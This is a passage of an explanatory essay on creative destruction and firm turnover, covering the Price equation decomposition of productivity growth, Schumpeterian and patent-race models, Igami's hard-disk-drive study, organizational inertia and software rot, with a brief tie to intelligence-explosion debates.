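# Creative destruction and firm turnover: whether improvement comes from replacing firms or from firms improving themselves

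## Two ways a group of firms can become more productive

Creative destruction is innovation that takes a product or a market away from its current producer. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), called it "the essential fact about capitalism", and his examples include the shift from the mail coach to the aeroplane and from the charcoal furnace to the modern steelworks. The innovator may be a new firm or an established rival. Firm turnover is narrower, covering only the entry of new firms and the exit of old ones. Economists study both to understand why economies grow richer, since output per person can rise because firms improve or because better firms replace worse ones.

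A firm is a business under one ownership, and an establishment is one physical site, such as a shop or a plant. A supermarket chain, for example, is a single firm with hundreds of establishments. An incumbent is a firm already operating in a market when the study period begins. An entrant starts operating during that period, though the age limit for entrants varies by study. A company founded in 1995 is therefore an entrant in a study of the 1990s but an incumbent in a study of the 2000s.

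Productivity is output divided by input. Labour productivity is output per worker, and total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined, including machinery. A factory that buys robots and lays off half its staff may double its labour productivity while its TFP hardly changes.

### The same average by two routes

Suppose a market has two firms with 100 workers each. Workers at the better firm each make 10 units a day and workers at the other make 6, so the average is 8. If both firms find a way to make one more unit per worker, the average rises to 9. The average also rises to 9 if neither firm improves but the better one grows until it employs 150 of the 200 workers, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. Total output is 1,800 units a day in both cases, so you can't tell from the totals alone which change occurred.

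The average productivity of a group of firms can rise through firm-level improvement, where individual firms become more productive, or through population-level improvement, where more productive firms grow or enter and less productive ones shrink or exit.

Biologists face the same problem when the average of some trait changes in a population, and in the early 1970s George Price published an equation that separates the two routes exactly. Andersen (2004), in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, applied it to the productivity of firms, and quoted a remark by the economist Stanley Metcalfe that his colleagues had for years been "using the Price equation without realising it". Holm (2014) likewise describes the most common method of splitting up productivity growth as a slight generalization of Price's. In the notation of Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change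 in economic evolution*, with a capital Z for the average, it reads:

ΔZ = Cov(ω, z) + E(ωΔz)

Here z is a firm's productivity at the start, Δz is its change, and ΔZ is the change in the size-weighted average across all firms. A firm's relative growth, ω (omega), is its market share at the end divided by its share at the start. When the better firm's share rises from 50% to 75%, its ω is 1.5 and the other firm's is 0.5.

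Cov(ω, z), the selection term, is the covariance of growth with productivity. For each firm, we multiply its growth minus the average of 1 by its productivity minus the average of 8, then average the results across firms. The better firm gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the worse one gives −0.5 × −2 = 1, so the covariance is 1, which accounts for the entire rise from 8 to 9. The term is positive when the more productive firms grow faster, zero when growth is unrelated to productivity, and negative when the less productive firms grow faster.

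E(ωΔz) is the average change within firms. The ω makes each firm's change count in proportion to its share at the end of the period. Andersen calls this the innovation effect, but it also includes imitation and learning. It can be negative if firms forget what they knew.

| What happens | New average | Selection term | Within-firm term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms improve by 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| The better firm grows to 75% | 9 | 1 | 0 |
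| Both firms improve by 1 and the better one grows to 75% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the better firm improves by 1, and it grows to 75% | 9.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the improving firm began with half the market, so at its old size its extra unit would have added 0.5 to the average. The other 0.25 arises only because that firm also grew. Price's equation includes this amount in the within-firm term, while other schemes report it separately. *Creative Destruction and the Measurement of Productivity Change* (Metcalfe and Ramlogan, 2006) shows that there is no unique way to make the split, so it is worth checking how any reported percentage was calculated. Price's equation also follows only firms with a counterpart at both dates, so accounts of whole industries add separate terms for entry and exit.

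The gains from selection alone eventually shrink. Andersen and Holm rewrite the covariance as a slope multiplied by the variance of productivity, where the slope measures how strongly growth follows productivity. In the two-firm market, the slope is 0.25 and the variance is 4, so selection adds 1 to average productivity. Once the better firm has 75% of the market, the variance has fallen to 3, so with the same slope the next round adds only 0.75. The average approaches 10 but cannot exceed it, because 10 is the better firm's productivity. Moving workers from bad firms to good ones spreads the best existing practice, but improving on that practice requires something new from an incumbent or an entrant.

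Whether a gain counts as a firm improving itself also depends on which units are compared. Suppose the firm with a productivity of 10 runs two equally large plants, one at 12 and one at 8, and shifts work until the better plant has three quarters of it. The firm's productivity rises to 11. A comparison of firms would count this as improvement within the firm, although neither plant changed. Andersen shows that Price's equation can be applied again to the within-firm term, to separate selection among plants or work groups from whatever improvement remains, and that this can be repeated at lower levels until there is nothing left to select among.

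This accounting does not identify causes. Andersen and Holm observe that in biology the within-member term is many times smaller than the selection term, whereas in productivity data selection often makes up a relatively small share of the total. They attribute this partly to the use of whole firms as the unit and partly to managers changing course in response to selection pressure on the firm. If a company modernizes because a rival is about to bankrupt it, the gain is counted entirely in the within-firm term, so that term can be large even when the improvement would not have happened without rivals.

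### Schumpeter's new firms and large firms

Schumpeter described both routes, though without the algebra. *The Theory of Economic Development* was published in German in 1911 and in English, from a revised edition, in 1934. The English text defines development as carrying out "new combinations": a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of materials, or a new organization of an industry. Schumpeter excluded changes made in small steps, such as a little shop growing into a department store through continual adaptation. A railway counts as development because adding more mail coaches never produces one.

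In Schumpeter's account, new combinations generally come from new firms that start up alongside the old ones. As he put it, "it is not the owner of stage-coaches who builds railways". An established firm pays for labour and materials out of last year's sales. A new firm has no past sales, so it borrows purchasing power that banks create and uses it to outbid existing producers for workers and materials already in use. Schumpeter assumed for clarity that no resources were idle, which means that the new firm must take all its workers and materials from older firms.

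By 1942 Schumpeter's account of innovation centred on large companies. He looked at the items in a worker's budget that had improved most and traced the improvement to large companies more than to small competitive ones. He wrote that the first thing a modern company does when it can afford to is set up a research department whose staff know that their living depends on finding improvements. Technical progress was becoming the routine work of trained specialists. He also argued that fierce competition might be bad for innovation, because nobody will pay to introduce a new product if anyone can copy it at once.

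Schumpeter's best example was the Aluminum Company of America, which for decades was the only American seller of its basic product. Between 1890 and 1929 the price fell to about 12% of its starting level, and output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. This is evidence against the view that a firm without rivals must stagnate, but it is weaker than it looks because there was no competitive aluminium industry for comparison. Schumpeter also denied that the company was a true monopoly, since it had to build up demand for its product. He believed more generally that the threat of competition from new products puts pressure even on a firm that is alone in its field, before that competition arrives.

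Later economists labelled the accounts in the earlier and later books Schumpeter Mark I and Schumpeter Mark II. *Technological Regimes and Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation* (Breschi, Malerba and Orsenigo, 2000) credits the labels to two books of 1982, one by Nelson and Winter and one by Kamien and Schwartz, while another paper, *Technological Regimes*, credits Freeman, also in 1982. Langlois (2026) argues that Schumpeter did not change his mind after watching American corporations, although the numbering suggests that he did. In the 1934 text, Schumpeter already predicts that the entrepreneur will lose importance as calculation improves, and compares this to the decline of the military commander, just as he does in the 1942 book. He also says that where great combines grow up, innovation must increasingly become their internal affair. Langlois seems right about this. In Schumpeter's telling,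 it was capitalism that changed. Langlois adds that Schumpeter was wrong to expect innovation to become routine, because science cannot replace the practical knowledge of particular times and places that entrepreneurs use.

The labels remain useful as names for two kinds of industry. Breschi and his colleagues measured them with European patent data. In a Mark II industry, the top four patenting firms hold a large share of patents, the ranking of innovators stays stable, and few applications come from first-time applicants. A Mark I industry shows the opposite pattern. They found Mark II where each advance builds heavily on the last, innovators can protect their work from imitators, the knowledge is close to basic science, and opportunities for innovation are fewer. In 2021 Fontana, Martinelli and Alessandro Nuvolari repeated much of the analysis and judged the distinction still useful. An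 industry can move between the two, typically starting as Mark I, maturing into Mark II, and sometimes reverting when a new technology displaces the leaders.

The distinction between Mark I and Mark II is not the same as the distinction between population-level and firm-level improvement. A first-time patent applicant may be an old company. Creative destruction can also happen without any entrant, when one large incumbent takes a market from another.

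### From companies to a general claim

The question of how companies improve also comes up in arguments about an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which an AI repeatedly uses its improved abilities to improve itself further and soon far surpasses everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea in a series of blog posts that began in 2008, and the collected posts are still a standard reference. A blog post titled *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* used organizations as a comparison. Companies can already do things no single person can, and they spend money on analysts and software to make better decisions, yet none has far surpassed the rest. This may mean that self-improvement has limits that only replacement overcomes. But companies may be a poor guide, because their staff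 are human. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay whose writer gave its picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, points out that owners could copy, merge and scale AI workers in ways that no employer can with people.

The inference from companies to any system without competitors rests on three claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

1. Individual firms stop improving and get replaced. If so, improvement within a firm should fade as the firm ages, and its successor should be a different firm.
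2. Most aggregate improvement comes from replacement. This could be true even if old firms never stopped improving, provided that new ones were enough of an advance on those they displaced.
3. A system with no rivals would therefore stall. In Price's equation a population of one has no variance and hence no selection term, so everything depends on how much the system would improve from within when nothing could displace it. The share of growth that comes from replacement in a competitive market does not settle that, since the firms in such a market all have rivals.

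## Economic models of why entrants or incumbents innovate

An established firm may leave an innovation to an outsider even when its own researchers are just as good, because the innovation is worth less to a firm that already has the market. Since the early 1960s, economists have built models around this difference in incentives. In most of them, an established firm can lose its place even though all firms have the same abilities.

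### The replacement effect

Suppose a monopolist expects 60 in profit from its market over the coming years, and a new process would raise that to 100, so the process is worth 40 to the monopolist. An outsider who could use the process to take the whole market would gain 100, because it has no existing profit to lose. If the research costs 30, either would pay for it, but if it costs 70, only the outsider would.

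Arrow (1962) made this argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* for inventions that lower the cost of making a product. Jean Tirole later named the incumbent's weaker incentive the replacement effect, according to Gilbert's (2006) survey of the debate, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Arrow's outsider licenses the process to a competitive industry, where producers earn no profit, and collects a royalty on each unit instead of opening a factory. The royalty cannot exceed the cost saving, because producers would otherwise go back to the old method.

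How much the effect matters depends on the size of the invention. Suppose a product costs 60 a unit to make and buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p. A monopolist maximizes profit by charging 80, selling 20 units and earning 400. A competitive industry charges 60 and sells 40 units.

| Unit cost after the invention | Monopolist's gain | Outside inventor's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 40 | 2.0 |
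| 50 | 225 | 400 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.2 |

When the cost falls to 10, the inventor's best price is 55. The old method costs 60, so nobody using it can compete. Economists call such an innovation drastic. The gap between the two gains is then at its widest, 400, which equals the monopolist's old profit. But the ratio between the gains falls as the invention gets bigger, and Arrow proved that this holds generally. Proportionally, the replacement effect weakens the monopolist's incentive most for small improvements, contrary to the familiar story that incumbents keep polishing their products and miss the big change.

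Arrow defined monopoly as a market in which only the monopolist can invent. He considered a temporary lead that newcomers could attack closer to competition. His monopolist is therefore the firm in these models most like a system with no rivals, and its incentive to innovate is weaker but still positive. In the example with profits of 60 and 100, it pays for any research that costs less than 40.

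The ranking is less secure when others can copy the invention. Arrow conceded that a monopolist may be better able to keep the benefits, and Gilbert explains that without exclusive rights, more rivals usually means a smaller share of the gains for each inventor. The ranking is also less secure for new products, because a monopolist can sell the old and new versions side by side and charge different customers different prices, while a newcomer has only the new one. In one model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, the monopolist has more to gain than a newcomer competing against the old product if and only if the new product is the better of the two.

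### Innovating to keep a rival out

Arrow's monopolist faces no risk that another firm will innovate first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added that risk in their 1982 paper, *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*. They modeled research as an auction in which the firm that spends the most is certain to win the patent.

Suppose the innovation is not drastic, so the old product can still compete with the new one. If the outsider wins the patent, the incumbent will earn 30 and the outsider 40. If the incumbent wins, it will earn 100. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 70 for the patent and the outsider only 40. The incumbent's present profit of 60 no longer affects how much it will pay, because its profit will change whichever firm wins.

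The incumbent outbids the outsider whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together. In this example, the monopolist earns 100, while the two competitors earn 30 and 40. Competition lowers prices, so this condition usually holds when the old product remains usable. If the innovation is drastic, the incumbent would earn nothing if it lost the bidding and the outsider would earn 100 if it won, so each would pay up to 100.

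Pre-emption keeps the incumbent in place but may not improve its products. Gilbert and Newbery pointed out that a monopolist may patent a technology without using or licensing it, since the patent keeps rivals out either way.

Their result also requires that the patent block every other way into the market and that its owner cannot sell it. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, showed that if firms can trade patents, outsiders who are more efficient at research always win the patent race. With the numbers here, an outsider's patent is worth 40 to the outsider and 70 to the incumbent, so both gain from a sale at 55. The incumbent then keeps its market by using the outsider's invention, and a productivity account that follows firms would record the gain as the incumbent's own improvement.

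### When research is uncertain

Spending more on research rarely guarantees success. Jennifer Reinganum (1983) replaced the auction with a race in which spending raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at each moment. In this race, the incumbent spends less than the challenger on a drastic innovation and is more likely to lose.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a firm can buy guaranteed success today. If the incumbent doesn't buy it, the outsider may succeed anyway, and if the outsider fails, the incumbent keeps earning 60. The table gives the most each firm would pay.

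| Chance that the outsider succeeds anyway | Incumbent, if the old product can still compete | Outsider, if the old product can still compete | Incumbent, if the innovation is drastic | Outsider, if the innovation is drastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 55 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| 100% | 70 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

An incumbent under no threat faces Arrow's calculation, and one facing an outsider who is certain to succeed faces Gilbert and Newbery's. In between, innovating may end profits that the incumbent would have kept earning for some time, so it has less incentive to hurry. If the innovation is drastic, the incumbent always invests less than the outsider unless the threat is certain. If the old product can still compete, the incumbent may well invest more, and Gilbert mentions plausible numerical examples in which it invests at more than twice the outsider's rate.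 In 1985 Reinganum extended the race to many challengers and a sequence of drastic innovations, and found that the current leader always spends less than each challenger.

In Reinganum's races, past research gives no advantage, so no firm can pull ahead before the discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts these with races in which the outcome is certain, where even a tiny lead can make a rival give up and leave the leader to carry on as if it were alone. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race, in which the boat in front needs only to block the boats behind and has no need to go faster. But in simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003), a leader with a large stock of knowledge sometimes cuts its research and relies on what it already knows, while the follower spends more to catch up. *Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper, shows that an entrant can time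 its arrival so that the incumbent responds late or never.

### The quality ladder

The models so far concern a single market. *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, put the replacement effect into a model of a whole economy. Its central idea is a quality ladder, in which each version of a good improves on the last by a fixed proportion.

The economy has L workers, of whom n do research and the rest make the current version of an intermediate good used in final output. Each researcher has the same small chance of success, λ (lambda), so innovations arrive at random at an average rate of λn a year. Each innovation multiplies productivity by γ (gamma). The successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation arrives, when its profit falls to zero.

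The prospect of losing the market reduces what a lead is worth. If profit is π a year and the interest rate is r, the value of being the leader is

V = π / (r + λn)

At an interest rate of 5%, a permanent monopoly earning 1 a year is worth 20. If a new version arrives every ten years on average, λn is 0.1 and the same monopoly is worth only 6.7. Firms hire researchers until a researcher's wage equals λ times the value of being the next leader, which settles how many people do research. The economy's average growth rate is then

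g = λn × ln γ

If each version is 20% better than the last and arrives every ten years on average, growth is 0.1 × ln(1.2), or about 1.8% a year.

In this basic version of the model, the leader does no research. An outsider would gain the full value of the next version of the product, but the leader would gain only that value minus the value of its existing lead. Outsiders bid wages up until they just break even on research, and at those wages the leader would lose money on it.

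This result depends on the assumption that outsiders do the same amount of research whatever the leader does. Suppose instead that outsiders employ one fewer researcher for each one the leader hires. The leader's research then lowers its risk of losing the market, and this gain exactly offsets the money it loses on that research. It could do all the research itself, and the economy would grow at the same rate. Akcigit, in *Creative destruction in economic growth*, describes progress as disruptive because new technologies continuously replace "older technologies, firms, and rents". In this version of the model, growth requires only that new technologies replace old ones. Firms could stop replacing one another without slowing growth, provided that outsiders could still enter.

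Market growth can be faster or slower than the rate a planner would choose. Suppose final output is proportional to the quantity of the intermediate good raised to a power α (alpha) between 0 and 1. The number of researchers in the market satisfies

r + λn = γ × ((1 − α)/α) × λ(L − n)

while a planner who wanted to maximize the value of consumption would choose n so that

r − (γ − 1)λn = ((γ − 1)/α) × λ(L − n)

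The equations differ in three places. The market's equation has γ where the planner's has γ − 1, because an innovator is paid for the whole value of the new version, including the part the old version already supplied. Aghion and Howitt call this business stealing, and it leads to too much research. The other two differences lead to too little. The factor 1 − α appears only in the market's equation, because an innovator collects only part of what the good is worth to its users. On the left-hand side, the innovator allows for losing the market, whereas the planner counts the later versions that will build on this one.

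Suppose the interest rate is 5%, α is ½, and λL is 0.3, so the whole workforce would make 0.3 innovations a year if everyone did research. If each innovation is a 10% improvement, the market produces one every 7.5 years, and growth is too fast because the planner would want one every 10 years. If each is a 15% improvement, the market produces one every 7.3 years, and growth is too slow because the planner would want one every 3.75 years.

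In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, the working paper behind the 1992 article, Aghion and Howitt (1990) concluded that business stealing also tends to make innovations too small, since even a slight improvement can capture a whole market. Too much expected turnover can stop growth altogether. If firms expect heavy research after the next innovation, they expect the firm that makes that innovation to be replaced quickly, so nobody pays to develop it.

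The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the 2025 economics Nobel to Aghion and Howitt for "the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction" (*Press release*, 2025). Their basic model remains the usual starting point, and Aghion used it to explain long-run growth in a lecture after the prize (CREST, *Econ Nobel Prize Lecture*).

### How incumbents came back into the models

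Real incumbents do a great deal of research, which the basic quality ladder model leaves out. Tor Jakob Klette and Samuel Kortum, in *Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation* (2004), added this research by letting each firm own many products. A firm does research to take over products that belong to other firms. Success doesn't reduce its existing sales, so the replacement effect doesn't discourage it from innovating. An entrant is a firm that has just captured its first product, and a firm exits when it loses its last one.

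Klette and Kortum assumed that a firm's capacity for research is proportional to the number of products it owns. Suppose existing firms win products at a rate of 8% a year for each product they own, and entrants take over a further 2% of products a year. Each product then changes hands at a rate of 10% a year. Existing firms lose products slightly faster than they win them, so each firm eventually disappears. About 10% of firms that start with one product survive for fifty years, compared with about two thirds of firms that start with ten.

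In this model, firms do not get worse at research with age. A firm has the same chance of success per product in its fiftieth year as in its first, but it still eventually disappears through ordinary bad luck. The death of nearly all old firms is therefore not enough to show that firms lose the ability to improve.

In *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (2018), Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr added firms' improvements to their own products. If a product is worth 100, a 5% improvement is worth 5 to its owner, while a rival who takes the product over with the same improvement gains 105. Owners still make such improvements because only they can work on the existing version, and the cost starts near zero and rises with effort. Akcigit and Kerr also assumed that a firm's capacity to capture other firms' products grows less than proportionally with its size. Large firms therefore put more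 of their effort into improving their own products, while small firms and entrants put more into taking markets from others. Economists also use models of this kind to estimate how much growth comes from each source.

### Competition without entry

In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005) modeled industries with no entrants. Each industry has two permanent firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Aghion and colleagues assumed that if the leader moved two steps ahead, its rival could immediately copy the older technology and close the gap to one, so the leader does no research.

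A leader earns π and a laggard earns nothing. Level firms share between them whatever profit competition leaves. If they collude perfectly, each earns half of π, and if they compete as hard as possible, each earns nothing. We can measure competition by Δ (delta), which is the share of π that a level firm would gain by moving ahead. It runs from ½ under perfect collusion to 1 under full competition. When the interest rate is close to zero and the cost of research is half the square of its intensity, each level firm innovates at the rate

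n = −h + √(h² + 2Δπ)

where h is the rate at which laggards catch up by copying, without research of their own. More competition raises n, because firms that earn little while level have more reason to get ahead. This is the escape-competition effect. A laggard responds the other way, since all it can win by catching up is a place in a level industry, and competition makes that place less profitable.

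The table works this out for π = 0.5 and h = 0.3. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Competition (Δ) | Research rate of each level firm | Research rate of a laggard | Share of industries that are level | Innovations per industry, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

The inverted U comes from the changing mix of industries. When competition is weak, level firms have little incentive to get ahead, so many industries stay level, and more competition makes their firms innovate faster. When competition is strong, firms break away quickly and most industries have a discouraged laggard, so more competition reduces innovation overall. The inverted U is very shallow with these numbers, and with other values of π and h, innovation only rises or only falls as competition increases. Aghion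 and co-authors found an inverted U in the patents of British industries from 1973 to 1994, but the theory doesn't require one in every economy.

All the improvement in this model comes from incumbents, and neither firm ever leaves. But when the two firms are level, each innovates partly because its rival limits what it can earn without innovating. Rivals can therefore matter a great deal to improvement even in a market with no firm turnover.

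### Hard disk drives

Whether the replacement effect or pre-emption is stronger has to be measured. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, did this for the hard disk industry, a standard example of new firms overtaking old ones. Drive makers went through five disk sizes in about two decades. Everyone in the industry knew what the next size would be, so innovating meant bringing it to market. About half of the incumbents moved from one size to the next, and those that did moved about two years later than entrants.

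An earlier version, Igami (2013), describes the data and method. The data come from *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual industry publication covering the world's manufacturers. Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. An incumbent here is a firm that already made the larger drives, and an entrant is one that started with the smaller ones.

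Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, which shows how many sales of old drives an incumbent would lose by introducing new ones. Igami then inferred production costs, and from these the profit a firm would make with any given number of competitors. Finally, Igami modelled each firm as choosing every year whether to leave, carry on or adopt the new size, taking into account what its rivals would do, and estimated the cost of adopting as the figure that best explained the choices firms actually made.

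Igami then reran the model, removing one incentive at a time, and measured the gap between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted by a given date, averaged over the early years. In the estimated model, the gap was 10.3 percentage points. To remove the fear of lost sales, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one making old drives and one free to develop new ones, and the gap fell to 5.3 points. To remove the motive for pre-emption, Igami had firms ignore the effect of their own choices on rivals, and the gap widened to 16.5 points. In the published article, Igami attributes at least 57% of the gap to incumbents' fear of displacing their own sales.

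Adopting the new size cost incumbents less than it cost entrants, 1.99 against 4.60 in the model's units. If incumbents had struggled badly with the new drives, the method should have given them a high cost. However, the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up a business, and a firm that left the industry could recover about 4.00 by selling its assets. Subtracting that leaves only 0.60 for the innovation itself, so entrants may have been better at innovating even though they paid more in total. Igami could not calculate standard errors for these costs. The model also gives each potential entrant only one year to enter or give up, while incumbents can wait, and this may account for part of the remaining gap.

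One of Igami's simulations suggests that much of the delay was a choice. The simulation adds a patent rule, known to firms from the start, that allows only the earliest adopters to make 3.5-inch drives. Seven of the 11 incumbents then adopt immediately, in 1981, and no entrant gets in. From 1981 to 1998, society is 0.5% better off than in the estimated model because fewer firms pay to develop the same thing, a result that bears on Aghion and Howitt's point about excessive innovation. But weaker competition continues to hurt consumers, and once the years after 1998 are included, society is about 5% worse off.

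Igami and Uetake (2016) studied the industry's later years, from 1996 to 2015, when it shrank from about a dozen makers to three. They found that innovation rose with competition and then levelled off, rather than falling. Their simulations suggested blocking mergers once five or fewer firms remained.

### Incentive and ability

All these models explain replacement by what firms stand to gain, and they assume the ability to innovate. In Aghion and Howitt's model, any researcher can build on the newest version, whoever made it. In Klette and Kortum's, a firm's research productivity stays constant for as long as the firm exists. Neither model includes the possibility that organizations lose the ability to change, so neither could show it happening.

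Igami's study comes closest to separating incentive from ability, but it combines everything that made adoption hard or easy into a single cost. As Igami notes, incumbents may have suffered from organizational inertia and still had an overall advantage because of their experienced engineers and established customers. The finding also concerns a product whose design everyone already knew, so it provides little evidence on whether old firms are as good as new ones at discovering something nobody has thought of.

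The reason incumbents fall behind matters most when a firm has no rivals. If the only reason is that new products displace profits from old ones, a monopolist will still make any improvement that adds more to its profit than it costs, and its owners could get improvements sooner by funding more research. More funding would help much less if incumbents fall behind because they can no longer change.

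## Arguments that organizations are replaced because they cannot keep adapting

The best-known theory of why old organizations stop changing comes from sociology and treats rigidity as a consequence of being dependable. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1977) proposed studying organizations much as biologists study species, by asking which ones start up and which die out. The dominant approach at the time was to study how organizations adapt, but Hannan and Freeman thought internal arrangements and outside constraints restricted organizations too tightly for adaptation to explain much.

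In 1977 this inertia was a premise. In a 1984 article, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, they derived it as what Hannan calls a theorem. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, set out the argument:

1. Organizations that perform reliably, and can account for what they did, survive more often than those that can't.
2. To be reliable, an organization has to reproduce its own structure from day to day, with the same roles and procedures.
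3. A structure that reproduces itself well is hard to change.
4. The organizations that survive are therefore mostly ones that resist change.

An airline whose mechanics follow the same checklist on every aircraft is safer than one whose mechanics improvise. But to change the checklist, the airline must also change the training, the spare parts it stocks and the records its inspectors expect.

Hannan and Freeman's theory of inertia applies mainly to an organization's core features, meaning its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. They accepted that organizations often change other things. They also expected inertia to protect organizations, so that old ones die less often than young ones. Singh and Lumsden thought most of the evidence supported this, though death rates may fall with age partly because the weakest organizations die first. In this theory,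 therefore, an inert firm does well while conditions stay the same and gets into trouble when they change, rather than decaying until it collapses.

Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll later made the selection argument more precise in *The evolution of inertia* (2004). They proved within their formal theory that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, which no new organizations join. The effect is stronger when an organization's parts depend on one another in intricate ways and when its members cannot easily see its structure. The median can rise without any organization becoming more rigid if the flexible ones die, so a population of rigid old firms is weak evidence that firms become more rigid with age.

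Better evidence comes from following the same organizations over time. Singh and Lumsden collected several such studies.

| Organizations | Change studied | What happened with age |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary social services | Core features, such as the sponsor | Less frequent |
| Voluntary social services | Peripheral features, such as the chief executive | More frequent |
| US airlines | Core features, such as a broad or narrow focus | Less frequent |
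| US business periodicals | All features studied | Less frequent |
| Health maintenance organizations | Conversion from nonprofit to for-profit | Slower |
| Daycare centres | Strategic shifts | Rose and fell twice |
| Semiconductor companies | Distance from the original strategy | Greater |

Singh and Lumsden called the evidence mixed, but on balance it suggests that core changes become rarer as organizations age. The semiconductor result is compatible with that, since a firm that changes a little less each year still moves further from where it began. The social services result is fragile, because changes of every kind seemed to become more frequent with age until the researchers allowed for the time since the last change. These studies also counted changes without measuring whether they were improvements, and an old firm may leave its strategy alone because it works.

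### Routines that firms can search for

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), also began with stable habits, which they called routines, but left firms more room to change them. A routine might be a way of setting prices, hiring staff or deciding how much to spend on research. Routines act like genes because a firm carries them over from year to year, but a firm can also search for better ones. According to Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in *When More Selection Is Worse* (2017), the two assumptions that drive the theory are that profitable firms expand while unprofitable ones contract, and that unprofitable firms are more likely to search for new routines.

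A firm with bad routines can therefore shrink or find better ones, whereas Hannan and Freeman expected most of the change in a population of organizations to come from births and deaths. If trouble prompts firms to search for better routines, a comfortable monopolist will seldom search, even though it could. But its owners could make it search as a struggling firm does by setting a higher target every year.

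### Whether old systems rot

In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Robin Hanson hypothesizes that systems that adapt to particular contexts tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. He applies this to brains, cells, species, product designs, and software as well as firms. Software is the clearest case because its bits can stay the same for a century, so if old software is hard to change, the cause must lie in its design rather than in wear.

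Hanson explained the mechanism to the philosopher Agnes Callard in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Programmers divide a system into modules so that they can change one without touching the others. When a customer wants something that requires matching changes in two modules, programmers must keep those two matched from then on. After years of this, few modules are independent. Programmers can refactor the system, reorganizing its code to make it simpler and more flexible, but Hanson said that refactoring becomes less effective with repetition and that people eventually start from scratch.

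Some simple arithmetic shows why starting again can make sense. Suppose each change forces m further changes elsewhere on average, and each of those forces m more. One intended change then requires

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

changes in all. That is 1.25 changes when m is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When m reaches 1, the work never ends. A new system may be expensive, but if m keeps rising, it will at some point cost less than altering the old one.

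Hanson thinks firms also become harder to adapt as their parts come to depend on each other. A small firm needs few formal rules. As it grows, it creates its own, and a rule about salaries may have to match another about travel expenses. Marketing, manufacturing and design each come to rely on how the others work.

The weak point is the claim that m must rise. Callard asked why programmers don't make each change in a way that avoids creating new dependence. Hanson called this "a deep question" and had no good answer, except that people who write a lot of software see m rise.

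The computer scientist Daniel Lemire argued in *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015) that the reverse is often true. "Bit rot" commonly refers to software that fails because nobody updates it while everything around it changes, whereas heavily updated software can thrive. The name of Apache, a widely used web server, is a pun on how often programmers have patched it. Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, for one type of personal computer, and it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. By 2015 it had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers. Lemire credits modularity, which keeps m low in the arithmetic above. If a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, however large the rest of the system is.

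Lemire also suggested testing whether heavily modified software ages faster than software that people seldom touch, as it should if updates do damage. Lemire expected it to age more slowly, but the comparison would be hard to interpret because, as Lemire says, the best projects attract the most updates.

Hanson replied almost a year later by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. The more content a system holds, the harder its architecture is to change. In Hanson's view, Linux and Apache aged well because their architecture suited a stable problem, and people start over when a new problem needs a different architecture. Hanson gave the example of companies replacing Oracle's database with newer ones. Lemire had already said that Oracle's software was not built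 to run on thousands of servers in a cloud, so the two disagree less than it seems.

Hanson's distinction seems sound, and it resembles the one between core and peripheral features of organizations. But it weakens the original claim, because a system's age is no disadvantage as long as its architecture fits. The claim is also hard to test unless someone can say beforehand which parts are architecture. Otherwise, any system that lasts will count as one that never needed to change its architecture.

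Ben Babcock, a reader of Lemire's post, wondered how much of the original Linux or Apache code survives. He compared a constantly updated system to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks until none of the originals remained. Lemire himself describes programmers swapping old drivers for new ones inside Linux, and new software libraries competing with old ones. If software stays young this way, its parts are still being replaced. Whether we call this improvement or replacement depends on whether we look at the whole system or its parts, as it did for a firm and its plants.

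### Whether selection among firms accumulates improvements

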